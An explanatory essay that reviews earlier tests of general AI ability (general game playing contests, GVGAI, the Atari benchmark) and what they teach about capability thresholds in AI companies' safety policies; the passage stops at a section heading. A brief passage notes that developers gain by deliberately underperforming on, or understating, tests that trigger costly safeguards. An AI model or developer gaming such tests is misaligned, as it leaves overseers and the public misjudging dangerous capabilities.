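# How earlier tests of general AI ability fared, and what they teach about writing capability thresholds

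## What a test of general ability measures, and what a threshold adds

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing systems. Most benchmarks cover a single task, such as recognising what a photograph shows. A *generality benchmark* is meant to measure how broad a system's ability is. Since 2005 researchers have built many such tests, including competitions in games that the programs have never seen, a suite of Atari video games and a series of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. AI systems have passed some of these tests, and researchers have reinterpreted or dropped others, often without agreeing on what the results showed.

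That disagreement now matters in practice because AI companies have written *capability thresholds* into their safety policies. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a policy, contract or law requires somebody to act. For example, a company might promise not to release a model publicly if it can coach an amateur through building a biological weapon. The company needs a test to tell whether a model has reached that level, and the available tests share many weaknesses with the older benchmarks of general ability.

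### One task or many

The difference between a single-task test and a generality benchmark reflects two definitions of AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined it as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, another founder, defined it as the making of intelligent machines. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, observes that most research has followed Minsky, with the odd result that machines solve the tasks without having the intelligence. He therefore separates task-oriented evaluation, which scores a system on the job its designers built it for, from ability-oriented evaluation, which measures what the system can do, or learn to do, beyond that job. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, succeeded at a task, and Hernández-Orallo thinks it fair to say that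 the research team defeated Kasparov with the help of a powerful computer.

A person who plays chess well has had to learn the game, so the skill is good evidence that they can learn other things. Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that the same inference fails for a machine, because engineers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Adding more tasks does not solve this, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare for all of them. Chollet wants tasks that are new to both the system and its developers. A game would not qualify if the program had never played it but its developer had written advice about it into the code.

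Hernández-Orallo's notation shows what a test-maker has to decide. Let M be a set of tasks, R(π, μ) the score of system π on task μ, and p(μ) the weight that the test-maker gives to that task. The system's average performance is then

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where the sum runs over all the tasks in M, and E stands for the expected value, since scores vary from one run to the next. In a single-task test, M has one member. In a generality benchmark it has many, and somebody must choose them, weight them and decide whether to average at all. The alternative is to report the worst case, the lowest expected score on any task in M. A program that takes 70% of the points in nine games and none in a tenth averages 63%, and its worst case is zero.

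*Extended Intelligence* (2022) bases an objection on this need to choose. Getting the highest score on a chosen suite of tasks is itself one specific task, so the result describes performance on that suite, and experiments must establish any link to performance elsewhere. The objection is sound, but generality benchmarks still have some value as evidence. If the tasks are drawn at random from a large pool and nobody could prepare for them, a high score helps predict performance on the rest of the pool. It is much weaker evidence about tasks outside the pool, and showing that a test measures the ability it is named for (which psychologists call construct validity) requires a separate argument.

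### The four parts of a threshold

Suppose a website for board games holds tournaments with prize money, and its managers worry about players who secretly copy moves from a computer. They have software to catch this in chess, but for the hundreds of lesser-known games on the site, they rely on nobody having a strong program. They decide to act as soon as there is "a program that plays any board game from its rules as well as a club player". Nobody could apply that rule until the managers had settled four things.

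The *target* is the ability or risk that the people setting the threshold care about. The managers care about cheating, and a program's ability to play any game matters to them only because it would make cheating easy. They could have set a threshold for the risk itself, promising to act once more than one prize in a hundred went to a cheat. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, weigh the same choice for AI companies. They argue that a limit on risk is more principled, and that other industries have such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. But nobody can yet estimate the risks from an AI model nearly as reliably. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues therefore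 advise companies to use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

The *indicator* is the measurable result that serves as a sign of the target. The managers cannot test a program on every board game, since people keep inventing more. They might commission twenty new games, keep them secret until the day of the test, give the program the written rules and have it play each game against people. But the twenty games would reflect the tastes of a few inventors, and a program could do well on them and still fail at other kinds, such as games with hidden pieces. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) records the same difficulty with a more serious target, AI that rapidly improves itself. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the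 risk behind it.

The *pass mark* is the score on the indicator that counts as reaching the threshold. "As well as a club player" could mean half the points in a match against club players, but a newly invented game has no club players. The managers would have to recruit people, perhaps from chess and Go clubs, and decide how long they may practise, since every extra week of practice makes the mark harder to reach. They would also have to say whether "any board game" means all twenty games or the average over them. Even requiring a pass in all twenty leaves some doubt, because a program that fails at 14% of all board games still has about a one in twenty chance of passing twenty games drawn at random.

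The *consequence* is what must happen once a system reaches the threshold. The managers might write that everyone in a prize tournament will play on camera within thirty days. If they instead write that they will "review the policy", they could keep that promise without protecting anyone. A research benchmark doesn't need to specify a consequence.

### What a mistake costs

A misleading research benchmark mainly wastes effort. Researchers may spend years raising a score that turns out to mean little before somebody builds a better test. Chollet regards the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, as one such "red herring".

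A misleading trigger does its damage outside the laboratory, and it can err in either direction. If the twenty games are unusually hard, a program good enough for cheats to use may score below the pass mark, and the managers will believe the tournaments are safe and leave them unguarded. If the games are unusually easy, thousands of honest players sit in front of cameras for no reason. Governments face the same two errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

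People disagree about whether it is worse for a threshold to be triggered too early or too late. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that being unprepared for advanced AI would be far worse than preparing too soon. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* worried instead that red lines drawn too early could hinder beneficial work. Much depends on what happens when a threshold is triggered. Triggering it too early does little harm if the only result is more testing, but much more if a company has to halt development, and the company then has a strong motive to explain the alarm away.

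Bengio and colleagues note that a test can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a system that fails the test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further improvements. They conclude that decisions which depend on a system staying below a red line need a large *safety margin* between the level that triggers action and the level that would be dangerous. The games site could leave a margin by acting when a program takes 40% of the points against club players instead of 50%.

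A trigger also reverses the developer's interest in the score. A high score on a research benchmark brings prestige, so the usual worry is that developers have prepared for the test too well. When a high score on a trigger brings expense or delay, a developer gains by making only a half-hearted attempt to get the best out of its own system. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar concern that risk thresholds may give companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates.

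### If-then commitments

The safety frameworks of AI companies, the published policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards, grew out of a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states its form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if they are not. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on the framing. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues called on the major companies to make "if-then" commitments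 to cover the period until regulation was complete. The promise appealed partly because people could support it without agreeing on how near the danger was. Those who expected dangerous models soon could expect safeguards soon, while others could expect the promise to require little more than some testing.

Adoption was quick but uneven. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which METR has kept up to date. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Lawmakers have since adopted part of the idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the law has inspired similar frameworks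 in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which grades companies on safety, still urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full framework. It also criticized the leading companies' fuller frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds.

The Carnegie Endowment's worked example shows how much the capability a threshold is meant to catch can differ from what testers measure. The capability is that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The ideal experiment would give determined people without relevant expertise access to the model and basic equipment, with perhaps $50,000 and six months each, and see whether they had a substantial chance (more than 10%, say) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A control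 group would try without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers mostly use cheaper and much easier tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but one that does well may or may not be. If a model has the capability, the developer may release it only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

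Somebody then has to judge whether those safeguards are good enough. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore describes two thresholds in sequence. The first is for the dangerous capability, and the second is for whether the model, with its safeguards, is acceptable to release or train further.

### Met, reinterpreted, abandoned

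A milestone counts as *met* when a system reaches it and people accept that it has. It counts as *reinterpreted* when a system reaches it and people then change their view of what the achievement means, and as *abandoned* when people stop running the test or pursuing the goal. Any of these can happen to one part of a threshold while the other parts stay the same.

Suppose a program meets the pass mark by taking 55% of the points in each of the twenty games. The managers then learn that it needs a room full of computers, which no cheat could afford, and they announce that they had always meant programs that run on a phone. They have reinterpreted the target. AI researchers call a common version of this the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Critics describe it as moving the goalposts. Chollet disagrees because he thinks skill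 at a single task never did demonstrate intelligence in a machine, so on his view some reinterpretations correct an earlier mistake.

The managers might also find new games too expensive to commission and quietly stop holding the test. The rule would stay on the website, but nothing could trigger it because no one would be measuring its indicator.

Companies have already changed the consequences attached to their thresholds. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their systems approached stated danger levels, with some citing conditions that depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers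 share its concerns. Anthropic's own announcement (2026) supports the basic finding, since it says the company's policy will now separate the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. METR foresaw the pressure from competitors in 2023 and allowed that a developer might in some circumstances continue past its own limits because of the risk from rivals, provided that it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

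## Playing games never seen before: the general game playing competitions

The managers of the games site wanted to know when a program could play any board game given its rules. Researchers call this *general game playing*, and they were working on it long before anyone wanted to use it as a threshold. *Regular Games* (Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to a 1968 paper by the French computer scientist Jacques Pitrat. Thirty years later, a commercial program called Zillions of Games came with more than 300 games and could play others that its users wrote, according to *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (Sacré, 2026).

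Two contests then turned the idea into a test. The International General Game Playing Competition ran from 2005 to 2016, and its organisers revealed each game only when the match began. General Video Game AI (GVGAI), which ran from 2013 to 2019, used simple arcade games and never told the programs the rules. Both aimed to set tasks that were new to the system and to its developers, which Chollet later made a condition for a test of generality. Anyone who writes "unseen task" into a threshold will face the same choices as these organisers, such as when to reveal the task and whether to give its rules.

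### Writing a game down for a machine

Stanford University's Computational Logic Group was the main organiser of the first contest. Michael Genesereth, who founded the competition, and Björnsson, who co-wrote its most successful program, explain its purpose by contrast with Deep Blue in *The International General Game Playing Competition* (2013). They write that a program that does not know the rules until the game starts cannot rely on methods designed for that game, so good play has to come from the program and not from its programmer.

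The organisers needed a notation that every entrant's program could read. They used the Game Description Language (GDL), which expresses the rules of a game as statements in formal logic, built around a few reserved words. These lines describe part of noughts and crosses:

```
role(white)
role(black)
init(cell(1, 1, b))
init(control(white))
legal(P, mark(I, J)) <= true(control(P)) & true(cell(I, J, b))
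next(cell(I, J, x)) <= true(cell(I, J, b)) & does(white, mark(I, J))
terminal <= line(x)
goal(white, 100) <= line(x)
```

The arrow means "if", and a capital letter stands for any value that fits. The `role` lines name the two players. The `init` lines set up the start of the game, with the square in row 1, column 1 blank and white to move (the full description has a line for each of the nine squares). The `legal` line lets player P mark a square if the square is blank and P has the turn. The `next` line puts an x in a blank square that white marks. The `terminal` line ends the game when there is a line of x's, and the `goal` line then gives white 100 points. Other lines cover black's moves and the draw, which is worth 50 points to each side.

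The word `line` is not reserved in GDL, so whoever writes the description must define it as a row, column or diagonal of matching marks. GDL has no built-in boards or arithmetic either. A program can work out every legal move and every final score from the description, but it gets no advice on how to win. Describing noughts and crosses takes fewer than 50 lines of GDL, and chess takes several hundred.

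A program called the game manager runs the match, and nobody may help the competing programs while it lasts. The manager sends each player a start message with the player's role, the description of the game and two time limits. The start clock sets how long the player has to analyze the game before play begins, and the play clock sets how long it has to choose each move, usually some tens of seconds. The manager then collects the players' moves, works out the new position and requests the next moves until the game is over.

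Ten to fifteen teams entered in a typical year. After an open preliminary round, the best eight programs played a knockout. Each match usually consisted of three different two-player games, which the organisers composed or chose. Genesereth and Björnsson mention draughts on a cylindrical board, and noughts and crosses on nine boards at once.

Entrants could not have prepared for draughts on a cylinder in particular, but they could prepare for games of that sort, because every developer knew the family well. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) notes that most of the contest's games were variants of well-known board games or puzzles. All of them also had to fit the language, which in its basic form covers only games without chance or hidden information and so excludes poker.

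### From rules of thumb to random games

Noughts and crosses has about 5,000 possible positions, few enough for a program to examine them all. Chess has more than 10^40, so a chess program must stop looking ahead at some point and estimate how good the position is. Its programmer can help by telling it, for example, that a queen is worth more than a rook. The entrants at Stanford could not give their programs this kind of knowledge because they did not know in advance what game the programs would play.

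The first entrants therefore looked for rules of thumb that might help in any game, such as preferring positions that leave you many legal moves (called mobility) or leave your opponent few. Cluneplayer, by Jim Clune of the University of California, Los Angeles, won the first contest in 2005 by using the start clock to play practice games and work out how much weight to give each rule. It reached the final again a year later, where the last game was a kind of draughts in which a player who can capture must do so. Cluneplayer had put heavy weight on restricting its opponent's moves, and the best way it found to do this was to give away its own pieces, mostly with no chance of winning any back. Fluxplayer, built in Dresden by Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher, won the title, also using general rules of thumb.

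CadiaPlayer, by Yngvi Björnsson and Hilmar Finnsson of Reykjavik University, won in 2007 with a different approach. To judge a position, it played the game from there to the end many times, choosing moves partly at random, and averaged the results. This method is called *Monte Carlo tree search*. The hard part is deciding which moves to test most, since there is never time to try them all equally.

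The program keeps a tree of the positions it has explored, with a running average for each move. In each round it starts at the current position and works its way down the tree, picking at every step the move with the highest value of

mean + C · √(ln N / n)

where "mean" is the move's average result so far (0 for a loss, 1 for a win), N is the number of rounds that have passed through the position, n is the number of those in which the program picked this move, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, plays on to the end of the game, and updates the averages of all the moves that led there. When the play clock runs out, it makes the move that the trial games favour.

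The first part of the formula is larger for moves that have done well, and the second is larger for moves the program has hardly tried. Suppose C is 1 and the program has spent 100 rounds on a position. Move A has averaged 0.55 over 60 rounds and move B has averaged 0.50 over 10, while other moves took up the remaining 30. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, A scores 0.55 + √(4.6/60), or 0.83, and B scores 0.50 + √(4.6/10), or 1.18. The program tries B next even though A has the better average, because ten rounds are too few to judge B by. The second part of B's score then shrinks each time the program tries B. If B's average stays at 0.50 and the program tries no other move in the meantime, A's score overtakes B's after 34 more rounds.

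Genesereth and Björnsson call the effect on the contest dramatic. CadiaPlayer won again in 2008 and 2012, and by 2013 almost every general game playing program used some version of the method. It suited the contest because it works without a measure of what makes a position good. It does require a fast computer and the exact rules, which it uses to play the trial games. The contest had come to reward searching through a game whose rules the program had been given. This ability is real and broad, but narrower than the contest's name suggests.

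The programs were weak at recognising when a game could be split into independent parts. The organisers sometimes joined two unrelated games into one, so that each turn required a move in both. If each game offers ten moves, a program that treats the whole as a single game faces a hundred combinations at every turn. A person would see that the two games are unrelated and think about them separately. Researchers had published methods for detecting such structure, but by 2013 nobody had used them effectively in the contest.

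### One volunteer and two bottles of Scotch

In some years the winning program also played a demonstration match against a human. The human won the first match, and the programs won every later one through 2012, when CadiaPlayer beat the computer scientist Chris Welty.

The matches were entertainment, and they are little evidence of whether the programs had reached human level. In each, one volunteer played games the organisers had picked, and nobody knows how well he would have done against other people given the same few minutes to learn the rules. The managers of the games site wanted to compare programs with club players, so they could not have used the result.

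The contest proper didn't help them either, because it only ranked programs against each other. A knockout always produces a winner, however good or bad the entrants are. Genesereth and Björnsson are confident, with good reason, that the programs of 2013 could easily beat the early ones. But the contest never had a pass mark, so there was no score at which anyone could have said that general game playing had been achieved.

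Later winners included TurboTurtle in 2013 and Sancho in 2014, according to a list on a University of New South Wales site. The last champion was WoodStock, which came out of Éric Piette's doctoral work. His laboratory, CRIL, announced the win in *Woodstock wins the General Game Playing international competition* (2016). WoodStock broke only partly with Monte Carlo tree search. Sacré presents it as a break because it translates the rules into a set of constraints and reasons about those, but CRIL's own description also lists a method for spotting symmetrical positions and a sampling component, labelled "UCB" (upper confidence bound), that belongs to the same family of rules as the formula above.

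The contest has not taken place since 2016. Sacré puts this down to the limits of GDL, in which even changing the size of a board could require rewriting much of the description. Miernik and colleagues describe a wider loss of interest in GDL for similar reasons. A program had to use logical deduction just to find its legal moves, which made large games too slow to play, and complicated games needed very long descriptions.

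These explanations come from people with an interest in GDL's successors. Piette supervised Sacré's thesis and helped create Ludii, a newer system whose language has ready-made terms for boards, pieces and common kinds of move, and which has hosted its own contest since 2022. Miernik and colleagues were presenting a rival language that they say typically runs 10 to 20 times faster than Ludii. The complaints about GDL are specific and plausible, but they explain why researchers moved to other languages better than why the Stanford contest did not move with them. The Stanford contest may also have done what its founders wanted, since by 2013 it had led to a research community and several doctoral theses and national contests.

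The test counts as abandoned because no result ended the contest. Nobody announced that programs could now play any game, or that they never would.

### Video games without the rules

Genesereth and Björnsson had already described harder versions of their contest. In one, programs would watch examples of play and infer the rules. In another, which they called "really general game playing", a program would get only sensors, a means of acting and a meter showing how well it was doing. They did not expect anyone to work on that version soon.

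GVGAI moved some way in that direction. In *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*, Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues recall that after Deep Blue's victory, people began to doubt that playing chess took intelligence at all. GVGAI's founders saw the same weakness in the many contests built on a single video game, where success often depended more on knowing the game than on having a good algorithm. A car-racing contest, for example, produced faster cars each year, but also more engineering that was useful only for racing. So the founders hid the games from entrants. They added that one could regard playing unseen games as "a valid approximation of artificial general intelligence".

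The organisers wrote the games in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Tom Schaul had developed for two-dimensional arcade games. A VGDL description has four parts. In a game like Space Invaders, the first lists the kinds of object, such as the player's ship, the missiles and the aliens, and how each behaves. The second sets out what happens in a collision, such as a missile destroying an alien and earning a point. The third gives the ways the game can end, and the fourth shows which object each letter stands for in a text map of the level. Because a new game takes only a short text file, they could keep adding more, and by 2018 they had 120 games for one player and 60 for two.

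The first contest, in 2014, used thirty games in three groups of ten. Entrants received the first ten to practise on. The second ten stayed on the organisers' server, where entrants could try out their programs and see the scores but not the games. The final ten decided the ranking, and entrants had no access to them before the deadline. AI researchers call such secret test problems *held-out tasks*. The organisers also made sure the hidden games differed from the practice games in at least one way. In a game called Eggomania, saving an egg earns one point and killing the chicken earns 100, and none of the practice games had a single reward so much larger than the rest. After the contest, the final ten became the next contest's trial games, and the organisers wrote new ones to replace them.

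During a game, the program received its score, the buttons it could press, and the position of every object, along with a number for the object's type and a broad category such as "collectable" or "door". It did not receive the VGDL description, so it had to find out for itself whether touching a given type of object would help or harm it. It had 40 milliseconds to choose each action. If it took between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the game went on as though it had done nothing, and if it took longer, the organisers disqualified it.

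### What a simulator is worth

In the contest's main branch, the *planning track*, the program also had a *forward model*, a simulator that let it copy the current state of the game, try an action on the copy and see what followed. A program could learn that object type 7 was deadly by dying in a copy. Withholding the rules therefore limited programs less than it might seem, because they could use the simulator instead. Stanford entrants, who received the rules, could build a simulator from them. Entrants in both contests used Monte Carlo tree search. The 2014 GVGAI winner used a variant of it, and a plain version that the organisers had supplied as an example came third out of eighteen.

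Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) report in *General Video Game AI* that, even with the simulator, the best programs rarely won more than about 50% of their games in the contest sets. Many variants of tree search, and of a related method that evolves sequences of actions, struggled to exceed a 25% win rate across all the one-player games. An improvement that helped in some games usually had no effect in others or made play worse.

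The scoring did not reveal this. For each hidden game, the organisers ranked the entrants by how often they won, then by score and then by time. They gave 25 points to the first, 18 to the second and so on down to tenth place. A program could get the full 25 points for a game it never won, provided the others did no better. As at Stanford, the contest could identify the best entrant every year without establishing that it played well.

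The *learning track*, which ran in 2017 and 2018, removed the simulator. In 2017 a program had five minutes to practise on three levels of a game and then played two further levels for its score. The winner used a simple version of Q-learning, a standard method in which a program learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action brings. For 2018 the organisers made the contest much easier. They published all three games in advance, kept only some of the levels secret, and let entrants train for as long as they liked on whatever computers they had. There were two entries, both from the same group in Frankfurt.

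Perez-Liebana and colleagues give scores for the learning track but no win rates, so there is no percentage to compare with the planning track's 50%. But the 2018 scores can be compared with those of several programs that the organisers ran on the same secret levels. One pressed buttons at random. Another was a deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of neural network that had become famous for learning Atari games. A third, OLETS, was the planning program that had won in 2014, and it was still allowed to use its simulator.

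| Secret level | Winning entry | Random buttons | DQN | OLETS, with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, level 3 | −2 | −0.5 | 61.5 | 41.7 |
| Game 1, level 4 | 1 | 0.2 | −1 | 48.6 |
| Game 1, level 5 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Game 2, level 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Game 2, level 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Game 2, level 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Game 3, level 3 | 2 | 3.5 | did not play | 4.2 |
| Game 3, level 4 | 3 | 0.7 | did not play | 8.1 |
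| Game 3, level 5 | 2 | 2.7 | did not play | 14 |

The winning entry did worse than pressing buttons at random on four of the nine levels, better on two and equally badly on three. OLETS beat it on seven and tied on the other two. These results are strong evidence of how much the simulator helped the programs that took part, but there were too few entrants and games to judge well what learning programs could do in 2018. A well-funded laboratory might have done much better.

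The DQN's scores on the first game are the most useful numbers in the table for anyone who has to define "unseen". The DQN scored 61.5 on level 3, well above the planning program, and almost nothing on levels 4 and 5. All three levels were secret, but level 3 closely resembled one of the two practice levels, as Perez-Liebana and colleagues point out. If the organisers had tested only on level 3, they would have reported that a learning program had mastered an unseen task. Keeping a level secret ensures that nobody has prepared for that exact problem, but it may still be very similar to the ones they did prepare for.

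### "An approximation of general AI"

After two rounds of the contest, its founders again called the field an approximation of general AI, arguing that it leaves "very little room for game-dependent heuristics" (Perez-Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2016, *General Video Game AI*). That was largely true of individual games, but developers could still build in knowledge of VGDL games as a class, and the most successful did. YOLOBOT, which won four of the eight one-player planning contests up to 2018, first determined whether a game involved chance and then chose between search methods accordingly. The organisers acknowledge in their survey that attempts to make programs learn about a game while playing it relied on researchers' knowledge of existing games, for instance that some objects help the player and others do harm.

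The programs' rankings changed a good deal when researchers changed the contest's conditions. In one experiment that the survey describes, the organisers tested winners from 2014 and 2015 with a slightly inaccurate simulator, or with games that sometimes ignored the program's chosen action. The simple example programs rose to the top of the ranking and the good ones fell. YOLOBOT, which relied on finding exact sequences of moves, coped very badly with the noise. In another experiment, researchers edited the games so that the obvious rewards led players away from the best strategy, and the rankings again changed a good deal. These shifts suggest that the contest measured skill under its own conditions more than a general ability to play.

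The harshest criticism came from insiders. Spyridon Samothrakis co-founded GVGAI, and Dennis Soemers co-wrote the program that won one of its 2016 contests. They and a colleague wrote that the programs in such contests were "not general in any sense" (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*). Their main reason is that the programs are given a simulator, a perfect model of the game, which solves much of the problem for them. The programs then adapt to one fixed game after another. The critics propose testing programs on games whose rules change without warning. Rooks might start moving like bishops in the middle of a chess game, or a program trained on chess variants might have to play poker after a handful of demonstrations. The program would have no simulator in either case.

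Their criticism of the simulator is convincing, and the learning track supports it, but "not general in any sense" goes too far. CadiaPlayer played games its developers had never heard of, with no human help, and beat every rival that tried to do the same. It was general over a family of games with known rules, which no chess program of the time was. The inference from that ability to general intelligence failed. The founders had asserted it by analogy and never tested it. After Deep Blue, they had watched people decide that chess did not need intelligence. Ten years later, one founder came to a similar conclusion about unseen games, although the programs playing them had been losing half the time.

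### AlphaZero, MuZero and language models

While the contests faded, a stronger kind of game-playing program appeared elsewhere. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which mastered Go, began its training with positions from human expert games. Miernik and colleagues recount how its successors needed less and less help. AlphaZero, published in 2018, mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one learning method and no human games. It kept the tree search but replaced the random trial games with a neural network, which estimates who is winning and which moves to examine further. The network learned from millions of games that AlphaZero played against itself. MuZero, published in 2020, did not need the rules for its search. It learned its own model of how a game works, which served as a forward model. It matched AlphaZero's play and also learned Atari games.

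MuZero thus addresses part of the complaint about simulators, but neither program would have met the conditions of the Stanford contest. The developers knew which games they were training for, and they trained the system separately for each one with large amounts of computing power, whereas a Stanford entrant had only the start clock in which to prepare. A network trained this way on chess cannot play Go, which requires training a new network. Whether "the system" can play many games therefore depends on whether the phrase means the learning method, which is general, or a trained network, which plays only one game.

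To decide whether AlphaZero meets their threshold, the managers of the games site would need a rule stating how much time and computing power a program may use between first receiving a game's rules and starting to play. The Stanford organisers did state the time, in the start clock, so their test was better specified in this respect than most that followed.

Language models can follow rules written in plain English, so they need no GDL, but their training data already describes most existing games. One open benchmark from 2024 has them play each other at noughts and crosses, Connect Four and Gomoku, games whose strategy is easy to look up. In 2025 researchers introduced lmgame-Bench, which tests language models on several kinds of video game. They found that models misread the screen, that small changes in the wording of the instructions altered the results, and that the training data already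 contained advice on how to play. The first two problems can lead a test to understate a model's skill at games, and the third can lead it to overstate how well the model would play new ones.

Julian Togelius, another of GVGAI's founders, still considers the original challenge unmet. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* reports on a paper in which he and his colleagues argue that most of the famous successes came from systems carefully tuned to a single game, and that today's AI struggles with games it has never seen. The point about tuning fits AlphaZero's trained players well, but not language models, which nobody builds for one game. Evidence about how language models handle new games goes out of date within months, and the two contests cannot settle the question because both ended before such models could enter. The nearest successor is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that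 come without instructions.

Reviving the old contests with their old games would not help much. The GVGAI games and a large collection of GDL games are now public, so any company gathering training data can find them. A game that was unseen in 2014 may be in the training data of a 2026 model, even if the model's developers never deliberately trained it on that game. GVGAI's organisers understood that a hidden game can be used only once, and they wrote a new set for every contest. If a threshold relies on unseen tasks, someone must pay for new ones for as long as it is in force.

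## "Human level" as a pass mark: the Atari games

The two contests only ranked programs against each other, but another test from the same years compared programs with people. It used games for the Atari 2600, a home console that went on sale in 1977. In 2015 Google DeepMind announced in *Nature* that a program had learned to play dozens of these games at a human level. In 2020 another DeepMind program beat the human score on all 57 games that researchers were then using. The significance of that result depends on which human set the scores and how one combines the 57 results.

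### Putting a person on the scale

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software behind the test. A program sees the same screen as a human player, at 60 frames a second, and receives any change in the score. It chooses among the 18 actions that the joystick and its single button allow. Unlike the programs at Stanford, it doesn't get the rules, and unlike those in GVGAI, it doesn't get a list of objects. Bellemare and colleagues picked Atari because the games were varied, interesting to people, and written by outside companies, which kept researchers from designing tasks to suit their own methods.

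DeepMind's 2015 program was the deep Q-network (DQN), the design that GVGAI's organisers later tried on their own games. It is a neural network that looks at the last four frames and estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then a random one in case that turns out better. It learns by moving each estimate towards

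reward + 0.99 × (highest estimate for the next screen)

so that the effect of a reward gradually spreads back to the moves that led to it. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a fresh network on each, for 200 million frames. That is about 38 days of continuous play, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out.

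Nobody can sensibly average the raw scores, because Breakout counts in tens and Atlantis in tens of thousands. Researchers therefore convert each one into a *human-normalised score*:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the average score of a program that presses buttons at random. A program gets 0% if it matches that average and 100% if it matches the human. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reprints Breakout scores of 1.7 for random play, 31.8 for DeepMind's human player and 401.2 for DQN. DQN's result is therefore 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%.

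The world record for Breakout is 864. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, collected such records from a website that registers them. If the formula uses the record holder as the human, the same play by DQN scores 399.5 / 862.3, or 46%.

### Who the human was

DeepMind used one professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around twenty rounds of up to five minutes each, with the sound off. DeepMind averaged the scores to get its *human baseline*, the human performance against which researchers score a program. This baseline was much more careful than the previous one, for which Bellemare and colleagues had averaged five rounds by a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600. They stated that they were not trying to provide accurate human-level benchmarks.

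The two people played very differently. In Asterix, the best learning program of 2012 averaged 987 points, which looks like this against three possible humans:

| Human | Random play | Human's score | Value of 987 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (Bellemare and colleagues) | 288 | 620 | 211% |
| Professional tester (DeepMind) | 210 | 8,503 | 9% |
| World record (Toromanoff and colleagues) | 268.5 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% |

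The random scores differ slightly because each group measured its own. A journalist could accurately have reported that this program played at twice human level or at a tenth of it.

DeepMind also had to decide how close to the tester's score was close enough. It reported that DQN got more than 75% of the tester's score on 29 of 49 games, and on that basis described the program as comparable to the tester. If DeepMind had required 100%, DQN would have passed 23 games, fewer than half.

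A second set of human scores soon came into use. On Beam Rider, a shooting game, DeepMind's tester scored 5,775 points, but *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) lists a human score of 16,927. DQN's 6,846 points equal 120% on the first scale and 39% on the second, so the choice of table determines whether it clearly passes or clearly fails. Both tables label the column simply "Human". The 2016 paper credits its figures to Wang and colleagues, while Toromanoff and colleagues attribute the same figures to DeepMind's 2015 paper, which lists different scores. If specialists can mix up two baselines, a company and its regulator could easily do the same with a threshold defined only as "human level".

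### Adding up the games

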